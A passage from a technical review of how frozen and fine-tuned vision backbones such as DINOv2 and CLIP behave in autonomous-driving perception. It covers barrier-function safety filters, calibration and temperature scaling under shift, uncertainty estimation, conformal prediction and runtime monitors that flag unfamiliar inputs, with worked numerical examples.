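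Some cities are also easier than others. With a supervised ResNet-34 and lidar, the planner trained in Singapore scored 41.0 there and 57.9 in Las Vegas, where it had not trained. An average over new cities therefore depends on which cities the testers included. A company that plans to move a planner from Boston to Singapore needs the results for that transfer, including the collision rate, rather than an average over other cities.

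### Safety filters on frozen encoders

Instead of trying to make the planner reliable everywhere, engineers can add a safety filter that checks each action and changes it if necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function B, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter picks the action u closest to the planner's choice u_plan:

minimise ‖u − u_plan‖² subject to dB/dt + γ(B) ≥ 0

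where γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. For example, let B be the distance to a stationary car ahead minus 10 metres, and let γ(B) = 0.5B. At a distance of 14 metres, B is 4, so B may fall by at most 2 metres per second. If the planner chooses a speed of 5 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 2. As the car gets closer, the permitted speed falls towards zero.

A camera doesn't measure that distance directly. In *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*, Yang and Sibai (2024) instead trained safety filters on frozen image features, using simulated crashes modelled on American accident reports. They compared four encoders, including VC-1, which was pretrained on robotics and navigation data. None of the four was from the DINO family. The table compares a method that learns a barrier function with one that learns directly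 to separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

| Frozen encoder | Barrier: safe actions allowed | Barrier: unsafe actions caught | Direct: safe actions allowed | Direct: unsafe actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 97.2% | 23.0% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 96.2% | 19.7% | 56.4% | 70.8% |
| CLIP | 94.1% | 38.5% | 35.0% | 82.7% |
| VC-1 | 92.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 91.8% |

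With the barrier method, VC-1 separated safe from unsafe actions better than a filter that was given the true position and speed of every vehicle (AUROC 83.0 versus 76.9). Yang and Sibai reasonably call the frozen encoders competitive, but neither VC-1 filter is close to usable, because one misses more than half of the unsafe actions and the other blocks almost three-quarters of the safe ones.

Part of the problem is that the researchers labelled actions in the crash recordings as unsafe only from half a second before the collision. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 7 metres in that time, less than it needs to stop, so a filter that learned these labels perfectly would still intervene too late. The recordings also contain only one action for each situation, which makes it hard to learn what the driver should have done instead. Yang and Sibai tested the filters offline, without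 letting them control a car, and didn't fine-tune any of the encoders, so it remains unknown whether the filters would prevent a crash or whether fine-tuning would improve them. The filters also depend on features that may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, which is one reason to add a separate monitor for unfamiliar inputs.

### What simulation leaves out

Simulated weather mostly changes what the camera records. In navdream's heavy snow, the road has the same grip as in the original scene, and the correct path is still the one a human drove in normal conditions. A sensible driver would slow down, but a planner that did so could lose points for making less progress. The score measures whether the planner ignores the snow, which is useful for testing a backbone but doesn't show whether the planner would drive safely in real snow.

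Short tests also miss failures that take longer to appear. Mallak and Maalouf ran each VISTA episode for at most 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or just under seven seconds. A policy that drifts out of its lane once a minute would pass most of these episodes.

Processing time also matters more on a real road. The vision transformer without pretrained features took about 17 milliseconds per decision in the study's tests, DINO about 40 and BLIP-2 about 2,355. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 33 metres while BLIP-2 processes one image. If the simulator waits for each decision before moving the car, the study's most successful policy, which uses BLIP-2, is too slow for a real car at that speed.

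## Measurements of confidence and calibration

Researchers usually measure calibration, meaning whether a system's stated confidence can be trusted, with the expected calibration error (ECE). Driving tests don't show this because they measure what the system does.

### Expected calibration error

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class. To calculate the ECE, a tester sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

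ECE = Σ_b (|S_b| / N) × |acc(S_b) − conf(S_b)|

where S_b is the set of predictions in bin b. The table gives an invented example with ten predictions and two bins.

| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75% | 55, 60, 60, 65% | 60% | 3 of 4 (75%) | 15 points |
| 75–100% | 85, 85, 90, 90, 95, 95% | 90% | 4 of 6 (67%) | 23.3 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 23.3 = 20 percentage points. The model is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one. If all ten predictions were in a single bin, the average confidence would be 78% and the accuracy 70%. The ECE would then be only 8 points, because the underconfidence and overconfidence partly cancel. Researchers often use 15 bins, but Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, warn that ECE can depend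 on the choice of bins and is unreliable on small test sets.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence scores. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every image has an ECE of zero, but a planner can't use its confidence to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Many studies therefore add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which also penalises uninformative predictions.

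In segmentation, the ECE usually averages over pixels. Road, buildings and sky fill most of a street image, so a system can be badly overconfident about pedestrians and still have a low ECE.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which Tomihari and Sato applied to their language model. With class scores z and a single constant T, the corrected probabilities are

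p = softmax(z / T)

Engineers fit the temperature T on held-out labelled images, choosing the value that makes the correct labels most probable. A value above 1 lowers confidence and a value below 1 raises it. The top class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

A temperature fitted on familiar images can be wrong for unfamiliar ones. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and the gap between their scores is the same for every image, in dry weather or snow. The table shows two such networks, each with a temperature fitted on dry streets.

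| Score gap | Confidence before | Accuracy on dry streets | Fitted T | Confidence after | Accuracy in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 82% | 2 | 82% | 55% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 0.5 | 88% | 73% |

The first network is overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this on dry streets, but in snow the network's confidence is still 27 points too high, and correcting that would take a temperature of about 15. The second network is underconfident on dry streets. In snow, its confidence would have been exactly right without temperature scaling, but is 15 points too high with it.

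### Newer networks under severe shift

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin). On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points, while ViT had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8 points. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6 points for ConvNeXt and 2.1 points for ViT.

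The team then tested the networks on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, snow and blur, at five levels of severity. As severity increased, accuracy fell faster than confidence. This made the older networks more overconfident but the newer ones less underconfident, which lowered the newer networks' ECE.

Temperature scaling removed that accidental protection. Compared with no correction, it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at severity level 4 and by 3.4 points at level 5. The more elaborate corrections that Hekler's team tried also made EVA worse at these levels. Under severe shift, the newer networks were still better calibrated after correction than the older ones.

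This pattern didn't carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the networks to medical datasets, training the head first and then the whole network, much as in LP-FT. When they corrupted the skin images in one dataset, the ECE rose along with the error rate in every network, including the newer ones. The researchers conclude that the earlier robustness came from extensive pretraining on similar images rather than the networks' design. However, the type of image and the training both changed, and they didn't test a frozen backbone, so it's unclear whether fine-tuning contributed.

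### Fine-tuned backbones and training from scratch

Roschewitz and colleagues studied changes that occur in practice, such as a new hospital scanner, a different tissue stain or a new site for a wildlife camera. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks. Some started from random weights, and others were fine-tuned versions of DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP, a masked autoencoder or, for medical tasks, BioMedCLIP.

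On both familiar and shifted data, the fine-tuned classifiers were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, even when the latter received one of the best corrections. A separate test indicated that the advantage came from pretraining and not from the larger size of the pretrained networks.

This result compares the ECE under shift of fine-tuned networks and networks trained from scratch, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning a backbone is better than freezing it. A frozen comparison would have been especially useful on Living-17, one of the eight tasks, because Kumar's team had found linear probes more accurate than fine-tuned networks on its unfamiliar animals. The main results also average over the backbones, so they don't show how well calibrated DINOv2 was on its own.

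Roschewitz's team also found that temperature scaling works better under shift when photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, are added to the images used to fit T. About one texture for every ten ordinary images was enough. This probably works because no class is right for a texture, so adding textures raises the fitted temperature and lowers confidence. It often made calibration worse on familiar images, as one would expect if confidence fell everywhere.

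### Frozen encoders under cloud and blur

The most extensive test of frozen backbones uses satellite and aerial images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared 16 frozen encoders, including two DINOv3 models, one pretrained on satellite images. They trained a linear probe on each encoder for four classification datasets, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

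The frozen encoders were well calibrated on clean images. Those pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 3.4 points, and the general-purpose ones had 3.8. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy across all encoders fell from 84% to 34%, and ECE rose sharply because confidence fell much less.

| Encoders | ECE under cloud, no correction | ECE under cloud, temperature scaling |
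|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on satellite or aerial images | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| General-purpose | 24.1 | 25.1 |

Lehmann's team fitted each temperature on 400 clean images. The encoders were already well calibrated on those images, so there was little miscalibration to correct, and the fitted temperatures did not reflect the effect of cloud on calibration.

Freezing the backbone therefore does not protect against overconfidence. It may still be better than fine-tuning, but Lehmann and colleagues did not fine-tune an encoder and say the question remains open. The heaviest cloud covered the whole image, and a classifier may be unable to identify the land underneath. If so, a well-calibrated classifier would have very low confidence.

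Good calibration on clean images was also a poor guide to choosing an encoder. The researchers ranked the encoders by ECE on clean images and again under cloud, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and values near 0 mean unrelated ones. The accuracy gained by discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence also shrank towards zero as the corruption grew.

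The same weakness appeared in segmentation, where the team used a larger head. Under the strongest motion blur, the expected calibration error (ECE) was about 3.5 times its value on clean images for general-purpose encoders and 4.8 times for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images. The road team could see a similar problem when a camera shakes, even if the team leaves the backbone unchanged.

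### Calibration during fine-tuning

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to a before-and-after comparison in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*. They adapted CLIP to a set of car models with prompt tuning, which adds trained vectors to CLIP's inputs, and measured accuracy and ECE after every epoch. Some car models were absent from the training images, but CLIP could still recognise them by name.

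At first, accuracy improved and the ECE fell. Accuracy on the training classes then levelled off, but the class scores kept drifting from the original CLIP's, and the ECE began to rise. On classes absent from training, accuracy eventually declined while the ECE rose. A team that picks the checkpoint with the best accuracy could pick one with poor calibration, so it makes sense to track both.

Lv and colleagues use this drift to correct the confidence. For each image, they measure the average difference z between the scores of the original and adapted models, and multiply the adapted scores by

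γ = α exp(−kz)

where α and k are constants. A large difference lowers the confidence, and a small one can raise it slightly. They report better calibration on 11 datasets and with five adaptation methods. A DINO backbone has no class scores of its own to serve as the reference, but a linear probe on the frozen backbone might fill that role. The CLIP experiments don't test this.

The four studies answer different questions.

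| Study | Comparison | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hekler and colleagues | Newer and older networks | Whether frozen backbones behave the same way |
| Roschewitz and colleagues | Fine-tuned pretrained backbones and networks trained from scratch | Whether freezing would have been better |
| Lehmann and colleagues | Frozen encoders | Whether fine-tuning would have helped or harmed |
| Lv and colleagues | CLIP before and during prompt tuning | Whether DINO, or full fine-tuning, follows the same course |

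None of these studies measures calibration in the same DINO backbone both frozen and fully fine-tuned, and none compares calibration across DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3. There is therefore no direct evidence for or against the claim that fine-tuning harms calibration more in a more general backbone. The road team could make this comparison on its own data by measuring the ECE of each version, frozen and fine-tuned, on dry and snowy streets, with temperatures fitted only on the dry ones.

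### Methods that estimate uncertainty

Other methods estimate uncertainty by comparing several predictions for the same image or by training the network to output an uncertainty value. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) tested four of these methods on street scenes, using the encoder of SAM2, the successor to SAM. The paper describes training only the decoder (the head), but its settings include a separate learning rate for the encoder, so the encoder was probably fine-tuned too.

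The table gives results for the smallest SAM2 encoder. Every method was trained on ordinary Cityscapes images, and the rain and fog are artificial. "Errors flagged" is the share of wrong pixels whose uncertainty is above the median for their image. Half of all pixels meet that condition, so random uncertainty values would flag about 50% of errors.

| Method | mIoU | ECE | ECE in rain | ECE in fog | Errors flagged | Time per image |
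|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 76.6 | 0.95 | 5.09 | 3.09 | 76% | 59 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.1 | 1.30 | 5.33 | 5.67 | 80% | 656 ms |
| Sub-ensemble | 74.4 | 0.65 | 7.07 | 4.82 | 92% | 315 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 76.8 | 1.76 | 0.84 | 7.46 | 81% | 203 ms |
| Evidential learning | 70.8 | 4.97 | 12.24 | 14.26 | 51% | 73 ms |

In the companion study *A critical synthesis of uncertainty quantification and foundation models in monocular depth*, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2026) fine-tuned Depth Anything V2, which has a DINOv2 encoder, to predict distances in metres. ECE doesn't suit this task because a distance is not simply right or wrong, so they counted a pixel as wrong if its predicted distance was off by more than a factor of 1.25 and measured how many of these errors each method flagged. These results are for ViT-L, with run times measured on the indoor images.

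| Method | Errors flagged, indoor scenes | Errors flagged, Cityscapes | Errors flagged, aerial images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 80% | 58% | 67% | 570 ms |
| Sub-ensemble | 73% | 57% | 58% | 132 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 60% | 43% | 60% | 173 ms |
| Predicted variance | 91% | 62% | 29% | 57 ms |

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on during use and runs the system ten times on each image. The average of the ten outputs is the prediction, and their disagreement indicates the uncertainty. This was the slowest method in both studies. The segmentation system needed 656 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 9 metres. The method's ECE was also worse than that of a single prediction in all three conditions. In the depth study, it flagged a good share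 of errors, but on Cityscapes it raised the typical depth error from 6.7 to 7.7 metres.

A sub-ensemble has one shared encoder and several heads with different random starting weights. Landgraf's team used ten heads and trained one of them on each batch of images. In segmentation, the sub-ensemble flagged the most errors and had the lowest ECE on ordinary images, but mIoU fell by 2 points. In rain, its ECE was higher than that of a single prediction. It ran faster than dropout in both studies because the encoder, which requires the most computation, ran only once per image.

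Test-time augmentation makes altered copies of the image, such as flipped or rescaled ones, and compares the predictions after reversing the changes. It needs no extra training. In the segmentation study, it had by far the lowest ECE in rain but more than twice the ECE of a single prediction in fog, so its calibration in one did not reliably indicate its calibration in the other. On Cityscapes depth, it cut the typical error from 6.7 to 5.3 metres, but its uncertainty estimates flagged fewer errors than random values would have. The altered copies included upside-down streets, so some of the disagreement may have come from the flip rather than from difficulty in the scene.

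Evidential learning trains the network to output evidence e_c ≥ 0 for each of C classes. With S = Σ(e_c + 1), the probability of a class is (e_c + 1)/S, and the uncertainty is C/S. For three classes with evidence of 17, 0 and 0, S is 20, the first class has a probability of 90%, and the uncertainty is 0.15. With no evidence, each class has a probability of one-third and the uncertainty is 1. The method needs only one run of the network, so it added only 15 milliseconds in the segmentation test. However, it had the highest ECE in every condition, and on ordinary images it flagged errors about as well as chance. The depth study didn't include it.

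The depth study's best overall method was also one of its cheapest. The network predicts a distance μ and a variance s² for each pixel, and training minimises

½ [(y − μ)² / s² + log s²]

where y is the true distance. If the prediction is off by 2 metres, this loss is 2.0 for s = 1, 1.19 for s = 2 and 1.51 for s = 4, so the network does best when its stated uncertainty matches its actual error. On aerial images, it flagged only 29% of errors. Landgraf and colleagues attribute this to the much larger distances, which inflate the loss, and recommend rescaling them.

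### Uncertainty from a fixed backbone

A team that freezes its backbone can still use any of these methods, but most of them would then vary only the head. If the backbone gives a snow-covered pedestrian almost the same features as road, all ten heads of a sub-ensemble receive those features and will probably classify the pedestrian as road. The heads are more likely to disagree when the features are unlike any in the training data, so a sub-ensemble can reveal unusual features. It can't recover a distinction that the backbone has lost, and neither can dropout in the head, evidential learning or predicted variance.

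The members of Lehmann's ensembles had even less room to differ, because each ensemble consisted of five linear probes trained on the same frozen features. Fitting a linear probe has essentially one best solution, so different starting weights may lead to nearly the same probe. With one encoder, Prithvi, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 2.6 points under moderate cloud and raised it by 2.7 under the heaviest cloud. Replacing the probe with a Gaussian process, a head that estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points.

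Stable features can even make overconfidence worse. Lehmann's team measured how far corruption changed the arrangement of images in feature space, on a scale where 1 means no change. Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had more stable features than general-purpose ones, averaging 0.82 against 0.61. But they lost just as much accuracy, and they made more confident errors on images whose features had moved a lot (14% of predictions, against 6%).

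One explanation is that the features lost information about the land without changing in a way the head could detect. Lehmann and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, partly because one encoder, Panopticon, had both stable features and the fewest confident errors. This possibility still complicates the case for freezing the backbone, because features that barely change in snow are useful only if they still separate pedestrians from road, and are dangerous otherwise.

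Unlike the other methods, test-time augmentation runs the backbone again on each altered image, so it can expose features that change when they shouldn't. But DINO is trained to produce similar features for differently cropped or coloured versions of an image, so agreement between such versions may reflect that training and be weak evidence that the answer is right.

Another option is to combine different backbones in a full ensemble, where each member has its own encoder. Landgraf and colleagues left out full ensembles because the standard method starts each member from random weights, which would discard the pretraining. Roschewitz and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing ensembles of three from classifiers they had fine-tuned from several pretrained backbones. These ensembles gave the best calibration in the study, on both familiar and shifted data. Correcting each member's temperature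 before averaging worked better under shift than correcting the average afterwards. For the road team, three backbones would require roughly three times the computation per camera frame.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. Suppose the road team wants the right class to be in the set at least 80% of the time, and has nine labelled images that it didn't use for training. For each image, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right class. It then takes the eighth-smallest score as a threshold.

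If that threshold is 0.70, the set for a new image includes every class with a probability of at least 0.30. For example, if the model assigns probabilities of 0.50 to pedestrian, 0.35 to pavement and 0.15 to road, the set is {pedestrian, pavement}, and a cautious planner would allow for a pedestrian.

The guarantee assumes that the new image comes from the same source as the nine. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls in the lowest eight is at least 80%. This holds however poor the model is, although a poor model produces larger sets.

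The argument requires the new image to be exchangeable with the nine, meaning that any order of the ten is equally likely. Snow breaks this condition if all nine show dry streets. The model will tend to give the right class a lower probability in snow, so the new score is more likely to rank ninth or tenth, and the set will miss the right class more than 20% of the time. The output does not show that the guarantee has failed. Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average, so a system could reach 80% overall while missing most pedestrians.

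Badjie and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, adapted the idea to street scenes with a system that accepts or rejects each pixel's label instead of producing a set. They filmed Lisbon from bicycles, labelled the pixels as path, obstacle or background, and fine-tuned DINOv2 and two other segmentation models with evidential learning. For each predicted class, they chose the loosest uncertainty limits that kept the error among accepted calibration pixels within a target. Separate limits for each class should stop good results on the path from hiding bad ones on obstacles.

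With a target of 1%, the results for DINOv2 on new Lisbon images were very uneven.

| Predicted class | Pixels accepted | Error among accepted pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 97.6% | 0.5% |
| Background | 96.2% | 0.4% |
| Obstacle | 67.2% | 37.4% |

The 37% error on obstacles misses the target by a wide margin and is hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. Before any rejection, about 16% of DINOv2's obstacle pixels were wrong. Even if the system had rejected only correct pixels, the error among the remaining 67% could not have exceeded about 24%. The 16% and 37% figures may come from different stages of training, or one may be a mistake. The 37% is therefore an unreliable estimate of how badly the method fails, but it is reason enough to check every class separately.

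The guarantee might also fail within Lisbon for other reasons. The rule for choosing the limits leaves no margin for chance. The team also kept each video sequence within a single part of the data, which prevents near-identical frames from inflating the results but means that the calibration and test pixels come from different recordings. Pixels from the same recording tend to share errors, so millions of them provide much less evidence than the same number of independent pixels would.

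In further tests on COCO's everyday photographs, Badjie and colleagues found that uncertainty matched errors less well and that rejecting uncertain pixels helped less. They recommend monitoring the system in use and recalibrating it when conditions change. The road team could use labelled images from dry roads and from snow to set separate limits for each. But the car would then need to detect which limits apply and recognise when conditions fit neither.

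## Tests of monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor checks a system's inputs or features during operation and flags those on which the system should not be trusted. For the road team, it might flag a street that resembles neither the dry nor the snowy images used for calibration. A monitor can use low confidence as a warning, but the head that produces the confidence only learned to choose among known classes, so it may label a mattress as road with high confidence. A monitor can instead ignore the head and measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images.

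### Distance from the training images

To build such a monitor, engineers run the training images through a frozen backbone and store the resulting feature vectors f₁, ..., fₙ. During operation, the same backbone turns each new image into a vector f, and the monitor finds the distance to the nearest stored vector:

d(f) = minᵢ ‖f − fᵢ‖

If d(f) is above a threshold t, the monitor flags the image.

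Suppose the store holds three street images with the features (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.8, 0.6). A new image at (0.936, 0.352) is 0.08 from its nearest neighbour, and another at (0, 1) is 0.89 from its own. To choose t, the engineers measure the same distance for familiar images that they left out of the store. If 19 out of 20 of these images are within 0.30, setting t to 0.30 will cause false alarms on about 5% of familiar images. The monitor then accepts the first new image and flags the second.

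A monitor that compares each image only with the average of the stored features uses less computation, but it can fail badly. Suppose half the training images show open streets and have features (1, 0), while the other half show tunnels and have features (0, 1). Their average points along (0.707, 0.707). An unfamiliar image with those features gets the maximum similarity of 1, while every training image gets only 0.71. The unfamiliar image's nearest-neighbour distance is 0.77, so the first monitor would have flagged it.

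Density methods avoid this problem by estimating how common features are in each region. A Gaussian mixture model adds up several bell-shaped clusters:

p(f) = Σₖ πₖ N(f | μₖ, Σₖ)

where πₖ is the weight of cluster k, μₖ its centre and Σₖ its spread. A normalising flow is a neural network that learns a reversible mapping from the features to a single standard bell curve, which lets it fit more complicated shapes. In both cases, a low density means that the image is unfamiliar.

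### False alarms when anomalies are rare

Setting any monitor to miss fewer unfamiliar inputs makes it raise more false alarms, so researchers usually fix one rate and report the other. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of familiar inputs that a monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) applies this definition to pixels.

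Studies of whole images often use FPR95 differently, to mean the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. That share is called the miss rate below. The false-alarm rate at this threshold is always 5%.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is far too high if anomalies are rare. The table shows the results for a million frames, or about 28 hours of driving at ten frames a second, if one frame in 10,000 contains something unfamiliar and the monitor catches 95% of those frames.

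| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

At a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor raises a false alarm every two seconds on average, and a car that braked for each one would be unusable. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would help less than if false alarms were independent, because consecutive frames look so similar that a harmless shadow may trigger the monitor in all of them.

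### The driving benchmark

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, British Machine Vision Conference, 2025) is the broadest test of these monitors on street scenes. It compares 19 frozen backbones: eight versions of CLIP, five of DINO, four of DINOv2 and two of Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO finds objects that match a text description and is not part of Meta's DINO family. Its image encoder is a Swin transformer whose training included labelled boxes.

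The team combined the backbones with five ways of modelling the training features: average similarity to all training images, similarity to their mean, a Gaussian mixture, a normalising flow, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the training features. The team used the Cityscapes training images as the familiar data for most of the monitors, and clear-weather images from ACDC for the real weather tests.

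The table gives miss rates for one backbone of each kind, all with a normalising flow. Lower is better.

| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO, Swin-B | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | DINO, ViT-B/8 | DINOv2, ViT-g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects on the road | 16% | 34% | 59% | 46% |
| Objects added by software | 2% | 49% | 65% | 69% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 48% | 52% | 83% |
| Heavy artificial fog | 0% | 10% | 9% | 54% |
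| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 35% | 33% | 80% |
| Real fog | 8% | 7% | 35% | 46% |
| Real night | 2% | 16% | 27% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 25% | 58% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 5% | 34% | 28% |

Grounding DINO did best on most tests and was especially good at detecting unknown objects (semantic shift). It also handled most covariate shifts well, except for real rain, probably because many of those images show wet roads after the rain has stopped. It missed almost none of the images with simulated raindrops on the lens.

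The choice of density method mattered almost as much as the backbone. On the software-added objects, Swin-B missed 83% with average similarity, 58% with a Gaussian mixture and 2% with a flow. On real road objects, DINOv2's ViT-g missed fewer with average similarity (30%) than with a flow (46%). No method was best for every backbone, so a team needs some unfamiliar images to choose a method, and those images may not resemble what the car later encounters.

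Far more of the artificial fog went undetected with DINOv2 than with DINO, which is surprising because DINOv2 is a general backbone with much better linear-probe accuracy. This is probably because DINOv2's features barely change in fog. That stability helps a segmentation head that has to work in fog, but it leaves a monitor with little to detect. DINOv2's larger and more varied pretraining set may explain the difference, since DINO is also trained to produce features that are insensitive to changes in colour and blur.

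Whether a monitor should have flagged a foggy image depends on the task model. If the car's segmentation model works as well in light fog as in clear weather, no alarm is needed. If the segmentation model uses a less robust backbone than the monitor, the monitor may accept images that the segmentation model gets wrong.

Keser's team also tested seven existing detection methods on a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. Most did poorly, but GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, missed only 6% of the heavy fog and none of the artificial rain. However, it missed 94% of the objects added by software. Some of the methods were designed for image classifiers, so they may be at a disadvantage with a segmentation network.

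To test the effect of pretraining, the researchers compared encoders with the same architecture. With a flow-based monitor, CLIP's ResNet-50 missed 52% of real road objects, compared with 63% for the ImageNet-trained version, but it missed 53% of the heavy fog, compared with 25%. Broad pretraining therefore helped more with new objects than with new weather. Grounding DINO's Swin-B missed less of both than its ImageNet-trained counterpart, although its training on object detection may have helped as much as the amount of data did.

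### Filtering flagged images

Detecting unfamiliar images is only useful if the task model does worse on them. Keser and colleagues tested whether this holds for three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a German dataset, and applied to the Indian Driving Dataset. They used Grounding DINO's Swin-B and a normalizing flow to rank the Indian images by familiarity, then measured segmentation accuracy on the most familiar ones. The table gives the mean intersection over union (mIoU).

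| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Top 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Top 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Top 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

All three networks did better on the images that the monitor ranked as more familiar, even though the monitor had no access to the networks. The largest gain was 5.8 points. This is good evidence that distance in feature space is related to segmentation errors, but discarding three-quarters of the images is a serious drawback, and the networks still scored well below what would be expected of them on German streets.

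The filtering test also needed a much looser threshold than the detection tests. At the threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images, this monitor rejects almost every Indian image, so a car using it in India would raise alarms almost constantly, even on streets that its segmentation handles well. The monitor can rank images by risk, but engineers still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

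Removing an image from a test is also much easier than dealing with it on the road. Keser's team acknowledges that removing images in its experiment is equivalent to a perfect handover to a perfect backup driver. A real car would need to slow down, stop or pass the image to a more capable model, and each option takes time and can fail.

### Fine-tuning and detection

The driving benchmark used only frozen foundation models. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind FisherTune, studied fine-tuning in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They treated ImageNet's 1,000 classes as familiar and images of other species, scenes and textures from four datasets as unfamiliar.

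With nearest-neighbour distances and no fine-tuning, a DINOv2 ViT-B had an average miss rate of 29%, compared with 54% for SigCLIP, an image-text encoder. DINOv2 did very well here despite its poor results on street scenes. Most of the unfamiliar images in this test differ from ImageNet in their main subject, whereas fog changes how a street looks but not what the image shows. DINOv2's pretraining set also included many ImageNet categories beyond the standard 1,000, which may have made some of the "unfamiliar" subjects easier to separate.

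When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on the 1,000 familiar classes, detection of unfamiliar images got worse on three of the four datasets. They note that earlier research had generally found that such fine-tuning improves detection. It can help by pulling each class into a tighter cluster, which leaves more empty space for unfamiliar images. But it can also hurt by removing distinctions that aren't needed to tell the familiar classes apart.

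A small invented example shows how. Suppose the backbone has three features, and fine-tuning shrinks the third to a tenth of its value.

| Image | Features before | Features after |
|---|---|---|
| Road | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Pedestrian | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Mattress | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, 0.06) |

Road and pedestrian are as easy to tell apart as before, so accuracy on the known classes doesn't change. But the cosine similarity between mattress and road rises from 0.80 to 0.997, and a monitor can no longer separate them. Training on the task labels did nothing to preserve the third feature, because neither known class uses it.

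In Kumar's linear model, fine-tuning would not change that third feature, since no training image contains it, but in a deep network fine-tuning can change it too. Zhao's team attributes the decline to a loss of generalisation, but the detection scores alone can't show which features were lost.

The result supports the view that fine-tuning can harm a general backbone. Comparison with earlier research suggests that a weaker backbone might have benefited, but the studies used different networks and training methods, so the comparison isn't controlled. Zhao and colleagues also showed that the harm was avoidable by replacing DINOv2's last layer with several copies, each trained on a group of similar classes, and using a gentler way of blending training images. The average miss rate fell from 29% to 17%, and accuracy on the familiar classes was slightly higher than with a standard DINOv2 classifier.

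They found that blending images in the standard way can make feature vectors grow longer during fine-tuning, which harms detection, so they added a penalty that limits this growth. Their own blending schedule without the penalty gave a miss rate of 30%, slightly worse than with no fine-tuning. Adding the penalty lowered it to 24%. This suggests that a team fine-tuning its backbone should track the miss rate on a few sets of unfamiliar images as well as accuracy, because accuracy can improve while the miss rate gets worse.

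### A frozen copy for the monitor

If fine-tuning improves segmentation but harms detection, the road team could run two backbones, a fine-tuned one for the task and the original for the monitor. With ViT-L, this means storing another 300 million weights and processing each monitored frame twice. With LoRA, the team can save memory by storing one backbone and switching off the added matrices for the monitor, but each monitored frame must still go through the network twice.

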